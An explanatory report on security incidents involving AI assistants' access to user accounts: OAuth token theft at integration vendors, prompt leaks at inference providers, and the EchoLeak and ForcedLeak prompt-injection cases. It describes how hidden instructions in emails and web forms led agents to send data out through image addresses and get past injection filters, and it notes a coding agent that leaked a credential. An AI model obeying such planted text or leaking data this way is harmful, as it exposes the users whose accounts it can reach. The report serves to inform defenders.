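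These controls have gaps. Details of a new application typically take 24 to 48 hours to appear in the administrator's list. Anthropic tells administrators to mark Claude as trusted if Google blocks it, but its instructions do not distinguish company Claude accounts from personal ones. A company that approves Claude for its own paid plan may therefore also let employees connect their personal Claude accounts. An administrator cannot delete what Claude has already retrieved into a private conversation. If the employee copied work files to a personal Google Drive and connected that instead, the company's list would not show the connection.

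### Deceptive consent requests through hosted agents

Context.ai was a genuine vendor that lost its tokens. Employees can also approve an application that belonged to an attacker from the start, as in the phone calls the FBI described. Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (October 2025) showed how an AI agent could make such a request look more trustworthy. The researchers tested the method themselves and did not report any real victims.

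One attack uses Copilot Studio, a Microsoft service in which customers build chatbots that Microsoft hosts. The attacker builds a chatbot that resembles Microsoft's own Copilot assistant and sends the target a link to it at a real Microsoft address. When the target clicks the chatbot's "Login" button, the browser opens a consent screen for an application that the attacker controls. If the target agrees, another genuine Microsoft page displays a numeric code, which the target types into the chat to finish signing in.

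The agent now has the target's access token. The researchers had added one instruction to its sign-in routine that sends a copy of the token to an outside address. Microsoft's servers send the copy, so the target's own web traffic would show no connection to the attacker. The chatbot then carries on a normal conversation.

The method worked best on two groups. An attacker who already controlled an account in a company could register an application there and ask ordinary colleagues for access to mail, calendars, chats and notes. An attacker with no such account could target the administrators who manage applications, because they can approve any permission an application requests on a user's behalf, even for an outside application.

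Microsoft had already tightened its defaults in July 2025 to stop ordinary users from giving an application access to all their files without an administrator's approval. Datadog Security Labs reported that a second change, planned for late October, would close the remaining gaps for ordinary users except access to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Neither change restricts administrators. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*, Microsoft acknowledged the problem and classed it as social engineering.

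Datadog advised companies to watch their logs for changes to an agent's sign-in routine, which might reveal that an intruder was using one of their own agents for this purpose. Datadog Security Labs' follow-up, *Copilot Studio logging gaps*, found that Microsoft was not consistently recording two of the four kinds of event the researchers had reported to it. If the attacker builds the agent in a separate Microsoft account, the target's company has no record of it being built, but it can look for the employee's consent, which Microsoft records in the company's own audit log.

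## Why does a breach spread further when one vendor stores many customers' credentials?

Unlike Salesloft and Context.ai, which stored tokens for their own products, an integration platform stores them for other companies' products. It holds credentials for many services and runs the connections, so a small firm building an AI agent doesn't have to write and maintain a separate OAuth exchange for each service its customers use, such as Gmail, Slack or GitHub. Composio, one of these platforms, connects to more than 1,000 applications. In May 2026 an intruder got into its systems, and about 5,000 GitHub connections leaked.

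### How an integration platform handles tokens

Suppose the maker of Marta's meeting assistant uses an integration platform. *Back to the Future*, a talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, explained how this usually works. When Marta asks to connect her Google Drive, the assistant's server tells the platform which service and user to connect, and identifies itself with an API key. The platform creates a record called a connection, which ties together one service, one agent and one user, and returns a link. Marta follows the link to Google and agrees, as she did before. This time Google sends the authorization code to the platform, which exchanges it for tokens and stores them in the connection.

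The assistant's maker keeps only the connection's identifier, which is not secret. When the assistant needs a file, its server sends the platform the identifier and the API key. Some platforms then return a current access token, and others request the file from Google themselves and send it back. The platform also renews tokens when they expire.

Marta sees much the same screens as in an ordinary OAuth exchange. Luo and colleagues warn that a user may trust an agent without recognizing the company that manages its tokens. Because the identifiers are not secret, the API key is the main protection for every connection the assistant's maker has set up. A thief who copied the key could use the connections of all the assistant's users without breaking into the platform's token store.

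If 500 companies use the platform and each has six connections, the platform stores 3,000 grants. An attacker who breaks into one company finds six grants, while one who breaks into the platform may reach all 3,000. If the 500 customers are instead agent makers with 100 users each, and every user has six connections, the platform stores 300,000 grants.

The companies would not necessarily be safer storing their own tokens. Suppose each of the 500 has a 2 percent chance of a break-in each year. On average, ten of them lose their tokens, which exposes 60 grants a year. If a specialist platform has a 1 percent chance, the average falls to 30 grants a year, but those losses come from a single breach that happens in an average of one year in a hundred and exposes all 500 companies at once. The comparison also assumes that attackers try equally hard in both cases. They have reason to put much more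 effort into stealing 3,000 grants than six, so the platform needs better protection than its customers to keep its risk of a break-in at their level.

### The break-in at Composio

Composio (2026) disclosed the incident on May 21 and updated its bulletin over the following days. It reports that the attacker tried many combinations of exploits, using attack patterns generated by a language model, until one gave access to an internal "agentic tool". Composio used this tool to monitor its infrastructure and report failing connections.

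The attacker then used the monitoring tool to gain elevated access to the Composio systems that automatically repair faulty connections. Next, the attacker registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox where Composio runs tools for agents. A tool definition specifies what a tool does and how the platform should run it, and a sandbox is an environment meant to isolate the code inside it from everything else. After several more steps, the attacker could run any code in the sandbox.

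The bulletin does not explain how the attacker got from the sandbox to the stored credentials. But a tool that opens an issue on GitHub must use a GitHub token when it runs, so an attacker would naturally look for tokens where tools run. NHIMG's *Composio breach shows internal automation can become the attack path* blames the execution environment for accepting the new tools as legitimate, and recommends that companies require explicit approval before anyone can register a new tool.

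Kapoor (2026), in *The Composio Breach*, written for the email security company Material Security, gives a different account of how the attack began. In this account, the attacker used a Composio employee's stolen Gmail token to read the employee's mail, found a magic link (a one-time login link that a service emails instead of asking for a password) and used it to enter the monitoring tool.

Composio confirms parts of this. In a separate notice, it reports that the attacker compromised the Gmail tokens of "certain Composio employees" and used magic links to get into auxiliary systems. It doesn't identify the monitoring tool there as one of those systems, or say that the attack began with the Gmail tokens. It adds that the attacker exploited this route from its staging system, where a company tests software before release, so the attacker could equally have been inside already when they obtained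 the tokens. Kapoor's order is possible, but it doesn't explain how the attacker obtained the first Gmail token.

### What the numbers cover

Composio lists 5,001 leaked connections to GitHub, 12 to Gmail and 29 to other applications. It says 19 of the 41 connections outside GitHub were its own test accounts. The company puts the total at about 0.3 percent of its active connections, which implies that it was storing roughly 1.7 million. It does not explain why nearly all the leaked connections were to GitHub.

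The small percentage is accurate but is a poor measure of the harm. Kapoor points out that a GitHub token can let its holder read and change private code, depending on its scopes, and the Drift attacker had already shown how much a thief can find in a company's repositories. One of the leaked GitHub tokens belonged to Composio and gave access to its production code. In response, the company obfuscated that code to make it harder for the attacker to find further weaknesses, and took its dashboard offline while it worked on the login systems.

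The percentage also leaves out the API keys. Composio found that 5,241 of them were in an auxiliary cache (a temporary store) during the breach, and that the attacker "likely" had access to it. Composio revoked these keys but did not confirm that anyone had copied them. Kapoor writes in one place that the attacker exfiltrated the keys and in another that they were potentially compromised. Kapoor's headline figure of 10,242 includes both these keys and the GitHub tokens.

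Adding the number of GitHub tokens to the number of Composio API keys is misleading even if the attacker took them all. A GitHub token opens one GitHub account, while a Composio API key belongs to a developer and may lead to the connections of all that developer's users. After the incident, Composio announced that it would hide stored access tokens whatever a developer's masking setting, which suggests that developers could previously turn masking off and use the key to read those tokens. If the attacker used some of the keys, the true reach could be far above 0.3 percent. Composio acknowledged that it did not yet know the full scope.

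### The forced replacement of keys

Composio widened its advice over three days. On May 21 the advice mainly concerned GitHub users. At 5 a.m. on May 23 Composio warned that API keys might have leaked, and at 11 p.m. that day it began deleting every key created before 11 p.m. on May 22, including keys that had never been in the cache. Developers had about 18 hours after the warning to install new keys, and Composio told them their products would stop working if they didn't.

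The deletion was crude, but it meant Composio did not have to find out which keys the attacker had. It did not invalidate tokens the attacker had already copied, so Composio also revoked access tokens across about 100 services where it could, and asked more than 50 other providers to cancel credentials. It could not cancel most of the API keys that users had pasted in for outside services. By then it was recommending that all customers ask their own users to revoke any credentials they had connected.

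A developer with 2,000 users had to pass this request on to people who had probably never heard of Composio. The users would have to visit each service, find the connection under an unfamiliar name and cancel it there. Composio's bulletin explains that deleting the connection in Composio would not necessarily end access, because the token might still be valid at the service.

### Hyperagent and its customers

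Hyperagent, an AI agent service, used Composio to reach its customers' other accounts. The breach exposed those customers even though, according to Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026), it did not affect Hyperagent's own systems or code.

Late on May 21, Composio told Hyperagent that the attacker had obtained GitHub tokens belonging to a few of Hyperagent's customers, and Hyperagent notified them the next day. On May 23, Hyperagent's investigators found more unusual activity connected with its Composio account. Composio could not rule out that other tokens had been exposed, and Hyperagent switched off every integration that ran through Composio.

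The possible exposure began at 06:00 UTC on May 21, and Hyperagent recommended checking from that time. In its bulletin, Composio asks customers to check their GitHub activity from 08:05 UTC (1:05 a.m. in California). A customer who followed only the bulletin would not have checked the first two hours.

Hyperagent independently checked that Composio had revoked the OAuth tokens. For services where a customer had entered an API key, such as Telegram or Vercel, neither company could cancel the key, so the customer had to. Hyperagent built a page listing each customer's old connections and their credential types. It warned that pressing "disconnect" there would remove the credential from Hyperagent without revoking it at the service.

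Afterwards, Hyperagent encouraged customers to connect services directly and began building its own integrations for Google and GitHub. This means one fewer company handles the credentials, but they are still stored together, now at Hyperagent. An intruder there could reach Hyperagent's customers, but no longer the customers of every other company on the same platform. Whether customers are safer depends on whether Hyperagent can protect the credentials to the standard expected of a specialist.

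Mintlify (2026), another Composio customer, used the platform to connect its Slack agent and workflows product to outside services. Its GitHub and GitLab connections had never gone through Composio, so the theft of the largest category of tokens did not affect it. Mintlify replaced the affected customers' credentials as a precaution.

### Flaws that researchers found in shared OAuth services

An attacker may not need to break into the credential store. Luo and colleagues looked for ways to make such a service attach a token to the wrong connection. They found 16 vulnerable cases among seven products and reported them to the companies. Their talk presents these as researchers' demonstrations and does not describe anyone using the flaws against real victims. Composio's bulletin does not mention the flaws in connection with its breach.

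In one of the attacks, the attacker signs up for an ordinary agent and asks to connect Dropbox, the file storage service. The platform creates a connection in the attacker's name and supplies a link to Dropbox. The attacker sends the link to the victim, who is signed in to Dropbox, instead of following it. If the victim has approved the same application before, Dropbox may skip the consent screen. The platform receives a token for the victim's files and stores it in the attacker's connection, so the attacker can ask the agent to read those files.

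In traditional OAuth, one application starts the exchange and receives the reply, so it can check that the same user is present at both ends. Here the agent knows who started the exchange, but the platform receives the reply and cannot see who is signed in to the agent. The fix is to send the browser back to the agent at the end so that the agent can confirm the user's identity. However, Luo and colleagues found that if the platform lets the attacker choose the address the browser returns to, this fix may send the victim's authorization code to the attacker.

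A second weakness arises when many agents share one registration. A platform may register once with Google or Dropbox and use the same client identifier for all its customers, so that they don't have to register themselves. Dropbox then treats all the agents on the platform as a single application. When a user approves a harmless agent, that approval also covers a malicious one on the same platform, and Dropbox may not ask again. The researchers recommend registering each outside agent separately, though this removes some of the convenience that attracts customers to the platform.

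They also showed an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, in which a malicious chatbot captured the code meant for another company's chatbot after a single click. The attacker could then access the second chatbot as the victim, even though its owner had restricted it to people inside the company. Microsoft had fixed the problem by the time of the talk, but several other products in the researchers' results were still vulnerable.

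*Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 40 vendors vulnerable to the first attack, and eight shared OAuth services in which one customer's agent could threaten another customer's users. Amazon's service for running agents was among those affected, and Amazon fixed it by confirming the user's identity at the end of the exchange and giving each connector its own return address. The researchers are also working on the OAuth standard. The IETF, which maintains OAuth, has an unfinished draft, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2026), that addresses threats discovered since the previous guidance.

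These attacks generally take one victim's account at a time and depend on a click. An intruder in the token store can take thousands of accounts at once without any clicks. Both risks come from putting one company between many agents and many services, because each customer then relies on the platform to keep its users separate from everyone else's.

### How Klue's customers lost their Salesforce data

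Companies that are not general integration platforms can also hold a large store of tokens. Klue sells market intelligence. Its Battlecards product, which gives sales staff information about competitors, connects to customers' Salesforce accounts and several other services. In June 2026 an attacker used Klue's integration service to collect the tokens for those connections.

Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that on June 11 the attacker used a previously compromised GitHub personal access token to add unauthorized code to the integration service. The code gathered customers' credentials, including access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Encryption in storage would probably not have protected them, because the code ran inside the service that has to decrypt them. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and told Klue on June 12. That morning, Klue shut down the affected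 servers, disabled the GitHub tokens and replaced its OAuth credentials.

The attackers got in with a credential that Huntress (2026), a security company and one of the victims, describes as "long-disused but still active". Klue had created it to test an integration with another company's product, then abandoned the integration. NHIMG (2026), a group that trains companies to manage machine credentials, cites Klue's statement that it gave the credential to an outside company in 2022 for a limited pilot, so the credential was about four years old. In its *Technical Analysis of the Klue Attack* (2026), Obsidian Security considers the main failure to be that such an old token could still change code.

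In its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, refers instead to a "service-account credential" and credits Klue with detecting the breach. Klue's later summary, based on CrowdStrike's investigation, is the better source on both points. CrowdStrike could not establish how the attacker obtained the GitHub token.

The attacker used the customers' tokens to query their Salesforce accounts directly. Among four affected organizations that Obsidian Security compared, the attacker reached two about three and a half hours after the first, and the fourth after about 11 hours. The first lost roughly 13.9 million records. The attacker took data from the fourth for about 12 hours overnight, covering more than 100 types of record, including support cases and file attachments.

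The attacker's traffic looked different from Klue's. Before the attack, the Battlecards connection had come mainly from Google's cloud, with the same client software and a recent version of Salesforce's interface. The attacker's requests came from new addresses and used different software and an older version of the interface. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) reports that the attacker used refresh tokens in only some of the affected accounts, presumably because the stolen access tokens lasted long enough in the others.

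Klue alerted all its customers on June 13 but did not say which of them had lost data. Three days later, current and former Huntress employees received an email giving the company 48 hours to make contact. Huntress then obtained logs from Salesforce and from Gong, which stores recordings and notes of sales calls, and searched them for the attacker's queries. It found that the attacker had taken customers' and partners' business contacts, prices and sales notes from Salesforce, but only information about Huntress employees from Gong. It found no sign that its security products were affected.

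Klue has not published the number of victims. FINRA names 15 organizations that confirmed an impact, including LastPass, BeyondTrust and Recorded Future. NHIMG's list of 11 that had come forward by June 25 adds only Gong, bringing the total to 16. The larger figure of 195 comes from a second extortion group, which had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and Huntress treated its list of nearly 200 names as unverified. The true total may well be higher than 16, since some victims will have kept quiet.

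Victims can't rely much on a thief's promise to delete stolen data. Icarus, the gang behind the original theft, told Klue in late June that it was deleting the data. But according to The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it*, a second group claimed to have stolen the data from Icarus and was already using it to threaten the same companies.

The Gainsight breach of November 2025 also involved OAuth tokens for a vendor's Salesforce application. Delinea's *From Drift to Klue* reports that Salesforce and Gainsight at first confirmed only a small number of affected customers. The attackers claimed roughly 285 further tokens, but Gainsight's later investigation suggested that these were several years old. If so, Gainsight had left old tokens in place for years, and the attackers' figure is a poor measure of how many customers they entered.

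## What is exposed through the suppliers behind an AI vendor?

Many AI vendors do not run the models in their products. They send the customer's text to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers for others, sometimes through a router that picks the provider. These suppliers don't normally receive the OAuth tokens for the customer's accounts, but they receive text that the vendor used those tokens to read. In 2026 intruders took such text from several of these suppliers.

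### One request and the companies that handle it

Suppose Marta asks her meeting assistant to prepare her for a call with a customer. The vendor's server uses her token to fetch five emails from Google, then combines them with her request and its own instructions to form the prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt contains the emails in full, including a database password that the customer's engineer pasted into one of them.

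The vendor sends the prompt to a router such as OpenRouter, which gives developers a single connection to many inference providers. The router forwards the prompt to a provider, which runs the model and sends the briefing back through the router. Some sellers on these markets don't run models themselves and pass the request to another company.

Encryption protects the prompt while it travels between companies, but each company normally decrypts it to handle it. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Dragos that every company on the route can see the whole prompt and response.

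| Company | What it does with Marta's request | What it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's vendor | Fetches the emails and writes the prompt | Emails, prompts, briefings, Marta's OAuth tokens and its own key for the router |
| Router | Chooses a provider | Billing records, keys for the providers, and the full text if it logs requests |
| Reseller, if there is one | Forwards the request | The full text, if it logs requests |
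| Inference provider | Runs the model | Security logs, samples for testing, sometimes whole transcripts |
| Model's developer | Often nothing, unless it also runs the model or a reseller sends the request there | The same as an inference provider |

Marta's employer probably knows only the first of these companies, but the others can still hold a great deal of the employer's text. Abdullahi reported in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (October 2026) that a leak at 302.ai, which offers many companies' models, had exposed private chats and business documents.

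### Notion's chats at Fireworks AI

Companies keep notes, documents and project plans in Notion, a workspace application whose assistant, Notion AI, answers questions and writes text. Fireworks AI is an inference provider, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. In November 2026, Fireworks disclosed its second security incident, which exposed customer data and some Notion AI chats (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*). A question that an employee typed into Notion could therefore be exposed through a company the employee had never dealt with.

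Notion told customers that the attackers had accessed chat transcripts for fewer than 1 percent of its workspaces, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). A workspace may belong to one person or a large company, so the percentage gives little idea of how many people or chats the breach affected.

Nobody could trace most of the transcripts to a particular customer. This gives some protection, since a thief who doesn't know whose chat it is will find it harder to use. But the text itself may name the company or contain a working password, and Notion cannot warn a customer to replace that password if it doesn't know which customer wrote the transcript.

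### Two million prompts with decoy secrets

Customers usually hear of such a theft only if a supplier notices it. Dragos, which specializes in industrial security, looked from the outside for such thefts. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts containing secrets to widely used AI services and watched for anyone using those secrets. Dragos's chief research officer, HD Moore, published the results on November 19 as *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026).

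Each prompt carried a unique web address and decoy credentials. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists AWS keys, server names and passwords among the decoys, which existed nowhere else. The AWS keys worked but belonged to empty accounts. If the researchers put a key in a single prompt, sent that prompt to one provider and later saw someone log in with the key, they would know which prompt had leaked, when they had sent it and which provider had received it.

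The decoys led Dragos to intruders at three inference providers, none of which knew of the break-in until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in began in mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest. Dragos sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to that provider during a few short periods in late October, and the attacker stole every request from those periods, including some the provider had rejected before a model ran. The attacker was therefore probably copying requests as they arrived rather than taking them from stored chats.

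The attacker tested some keys within hours, then searched the AWS accounts for files and more credentials and tried to add users to keep access. Someone working from a single rented server also used secrets from two of the providers, so Dragos believes one attacker broke into both.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. One marketplace sends each request to whichever seller offers the model at the lowest price, and sellers could turn on logging and read the requests they received. The people who used the decoys from these prompts appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, on a Mac in France, manually tried to log in with passwords from two prompts and also tried several AWS keys. One of those keys had come through a different router, which had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator told Dragos that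 the forwarding has stopped.

The researchers also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they could not identify. One seller added hidden text to every prompt, so a seller can change a request as well as read it.

### The Chinese lab that opened the links

Dragos also reported that a Chinese AI lab had opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts Dragos researchers sent to the lab's models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", so the markings apparently gave no protection. The lab's system also opened addresses from prompts that Dragos had sent to American companies hosting the lab's models, so those prompts had reached the lab too.

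Moore's article did not name the lab. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax as the company that exposed the data of users who had opted out of storage. MiniMax said in a November 24 notice, quoted by anoni.net, that its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some forwarded requests into logs and automatically opened some of them. It said it had switched this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the addresses from the logs. It also said it had found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or responses had reached outsiders in any other way.

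MiniMax's explanation fits much of the evidence. According to *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (Song, 2026), OpenRouter told its users that someone had opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after the prompts. A program working through a log could take that long. It is harder to explain why a program on another company's cloud later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts. The Hacker News reports that this happened only with MiniMax's models.

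In another case, someone posted a decoy link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace application, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt containing it. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters, so it concluded that the person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But the person could have found the link in a log of complete web addresses, so the case shows that somebody had kept the link, but not necessarily the rest of the prompt.

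### What the decoys can and cannot prove

A login with a decoy key is strong evidence of theft, because only someone who had obtained the text of the prompt could know the key. An opened link is weaker evidence, since security software may open links automatically. One large American provider was still visiting a decoy link more than two months after a single request to its search service. The provider had evidently kept the link, but search services also visit web pages as part of their normal operation.

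A prompt may have leaked even if nobody uses its decoy key, because a thief may copy the prompt without trying the key or may recognize it as a decoy. Three breaches is therefore a minimum. The experiment also doesn't show how common theft is across the industry, because Dragos chose which services to test and when, and one intruder at one provider can set off hundreds of decoys.

Dragos did not see any real customer's stolen text. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos considers such theft almost certain because the providers handled real requests alongside the decoys. This inference is reasonable, especially for the late October periods, because an attacker taking every request from Dragos had no obvious way to leave out everyone else's.

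### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on November 22, announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn 125 endpoints from its list of those eligible for zero data retention. An endpoint is one provider's connection for one model. OpenRouter withdrew some endpoints because of the researchers' findings and others as a precaution. It notified all potentially affected customers and reported that the tests had shown no breach of its own systems.

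OpenRouter removed three providers but had not named them by December 1. They may not be the three where Dragos found intruders, because OpenRouter was also responding to evidence that providers had broken their own data policies. OpenRouter is now adapting the decoy tests to run continuously and checking network routes for providers that forward requests to other companies. An endpoint has to pass validation before it can return to the list.

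OpenRouter links to notices from three providers, Novita, Phala and Together AI, and says some affected providers have published nothing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes Together AI's notice, which explains how one leak happened. The company had saved samples of customers' prompts, mainly from four days in June and July, to test its software. An AI coding agent then put a credential for the private store of samples into a public GitHub repository, and an intruder used it to download the samples.

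The data the intruder took included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers, presumably Dragos's. Together AI wrote that it was authorized to collect the samples. If so, the prompts could be in storage months later without anyone having broken a rule.

Some providers passed the warning on to their own customers. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised anyone who had used three of those models on its service to treat every secret in those requests as exposed.

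### What a promise of zero data retention covers

A provider that offers zero data retention promises not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. This is stricter than a promise not to train models on them. According to Anoni.net, turning off training in OpenRouter's account settings excludes providers that train on user data, but not providers that keep it. A separate setting restricts requests to endpoints listed for zero data retention.

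The promise of zero data retention reduces what an intruder can find later. If Fireworks had kept no transcripts of Notion's chats, for example, an intruder could not have taken old ones from storage. The promise offers much less protection while the provider is processing a request, because the model needs readable text. In two of the three breaches Dragos found, the attackers took requests marked for zero data retention.

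NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran models on the inference provider's servers. On November 8 the intruder could have watched requests on one server as it processed them, including requests in a "confidential mode". Confidential computing uses special hardware to hide data even from the company that runs the server, so customers choose it when they don't want to rely on that company's promise. NEAR AI does not report that the intruder actually read any requests.

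A promise not to retain data also binds only the company that makes it. If Marta's vendor obtains zero data retention from its router, the provider behind the router may have different terms, and so may a reseller behind the provider. Companies can also define storage differently. MiniMax kept web addresses in its security logs from requests marked for zero data retention, and a private web address can be enough to open a document.

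Marta's employer can rarely check any of this. It can't inspect the servers, and the finished briefing looks the same whether or not a provider has kept a copy. The vendor may not know every company on the route either, as customers found with the router that secretly forwarded their requests. Decoys can catch a provider breaking its promise, but an untouched decoy doesn't prove that the provider kept its promise. Even OpenRouter, which deals with the providers directly, learned of these failures from outside researchers.

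A vendor can rely on fewer suppliers by buying directly from the company that runs the model. Dragos considers this the option with the least exposure for anyone who doesn't run a model on their own machines, although the company running the model may still share data or suffer a breach.

### Stolen keys for the models themselves

Suppliers may also hold the API keys that customers use to pay for models. OpenCode makes a widely used AI agent for programmers, and its Console service lets a team share access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An administrator stores the team's keys in Console, which uses them to access the models on the team's behalf, so programmers never see the keys and can't leak them. But this concentrates the risk in Console, as at Composio.

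On October 16, 2026, an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the company emailed affected users the next day that the keys saved in their workspaces might have leaked. OpenCode said the affected users, all of whom had connected an outside model company, made up 1.4 percent of Console users. One workspace key may serve a whole team, so the breach could affect more people than that figure suggests.

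OpenCode linked the breach to "a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which takes a very large number of requests. An attacker with stolen keys can send those requests at the customers' expense, and to the model company they appear to come from the customers. Depending on its permissions, a model key may also give access to files the team has stored with the model company, but it does not give access to the team's mailbox or customer records.

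OpenCode also notified the three model companies. The security firm Safeguard advised users to replace every key they had ever stored in Console, including those added by other administrators, even if their billing records showed nothing unusual. It recommended that teams that keep using the service give it a separate key with a spending limit, rather than the key their own products use.

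## How can an AI assistant do damage without a stolen token?

The intruders in the cases so far had to steal something, such as a token, a key or a copy of a prompt. An AI assistant can also do harm with the access its user meant it to have, without anyone breaking into the vendor. An outsider may plant text that the assistant follows, or the assistant may make a bad decision on its own.

### The confused deputy

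A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy calls it "a nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file where it should write debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so the engineers let it write to any file in its own directory, which happened to contain the company's billing records. A user entered the billing file's name as the place for the debugging notes. The user had no authority over that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it write over the bills.

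Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging notes was correct when written, and became dangerous when the engineers gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its user and its own license, and had no way to specify which one to use for a particular file.

Marta's meeting assistant could act as a deputy of this kind once she let it send mail. In a prompt injection, the model receives a stranger's invitation in the same prompt as her request for a briefing. If it treats the stranger's text as part of the task, it can use her authority to find a contract and email it out, even though the stranger never had access to her account.

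Programmers can already prevent a similar attack called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written program runs them. They pass the form's contents to the database separately, so that it never interprets them as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never have such a fix. A model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give priority to its owner's instructions, or they can mark outside text as data. Both make an attack harder, but neither creates a firm boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore calls the model "inherently confusable" and advises against using one in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

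### What an attacker needs to steal data

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Untrusted content is any text or image that an outsider could have written or changed. For an assistant connected to a mailbox, that includes every email from outside the company.

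An assistant can also leak data without sending an email. When a chat window displays an image from the web, the user's browser requests it from an address that can contain data. If an assistant writes an image address that includes a customer's name, the server receives the name as soon as the browser tries to load the image. Links and web searches can carry data in the same way.

One connection can meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could let an agent read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes. Separate products can also meet the conditions together. A company might connect its assistant to a support inbox in January, a file store in March and a messaging service in June. Each connection may look reasonable when somebody approves it, but once all three are in place, instructions in an email to the inbox could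 lead the assistant to send files out of the company.

An attacker who wants to do damage rather than steal needs less, because nothing has to leave the company. The agent only has to read outside text and be able to delete records or send payments. David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their employer's data, and can draw on an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security exploited this with a single email. The employee did not have to click on anything, but did later have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve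 the email.

To make that likely, the researchers wrote a long email that covered many topics employees ask about, such as leave and the hiring process. They worded the instructions as if for the human recipient, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection. Copilot then picked sensitive information out of the material it had loaded and put it in the address of an image in its answer. Microsoft let the browser load images only from approved addresses, but one of these, a Teams address, would forward requests to any other server. The email also got Copilot not to cite it as a source, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect the email.

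An attacker could have taken anything in Copilot's context, which is the text the model uses when it answers. This included the chat so far and any files or messages Copilot had retrieved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May. Customers had nothing to install because Microsoft runs the service. Ravia knew of no setting that administrators could have used to stop the attack in the meantime.

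Microsoft says nobody used the flaw against a customer. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the company's disclosure ruled out exploitation, and the copy of the advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) has "No" in the exploitation field. Ravia also relies on Microsoft's confirmation, so all three accounts share a single source. Microsoft is best placed to check, but it also has an interest in the answer. An academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, has "First Real-World Zero-Click Prompt Injection Exploit" in its title. The product was real and widely used, but the only known attackers were researchers.

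### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's service for running AI agents on a company's customer records. Salesforce also offers Web-to-Lead, a form that a company can put on its website to collect inquiries, which Salesforce saves as sales leads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Noma Security hid instructions in such a form. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the leads, the agent carried out both the employee's request and the hidden instructions.

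Salesforce, like Microsoft, restricted the addresses from which images could load. One domain on its approved list had expired, so anyone could buy it. Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that the researchers registered the domain and showed lead data arriving in their server's logs. Infosecurity Magazine adds that contact details, sales plans and internal communications could have leaked the same way. A public web form was enough here, whereas the Drift attacker needed stolen tokens to copy such records from Salesforce.

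According to Nudge Security's timeline, Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025. On September 8, Salesforce took back the expired domain and began blocking Agentforce from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. The flaw was disclosed on September 25.

It is less clear than with EchoLeak whether anyone attacked a customer. Salesforce described the patches in its statement to Infosecurity Magazine but did not address past misuse. The magazine recommends that companies search their existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions. The search is worth doing even after the fix, because a malicious lead would still be in the customer's records.

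### Why closing one exit is not enough

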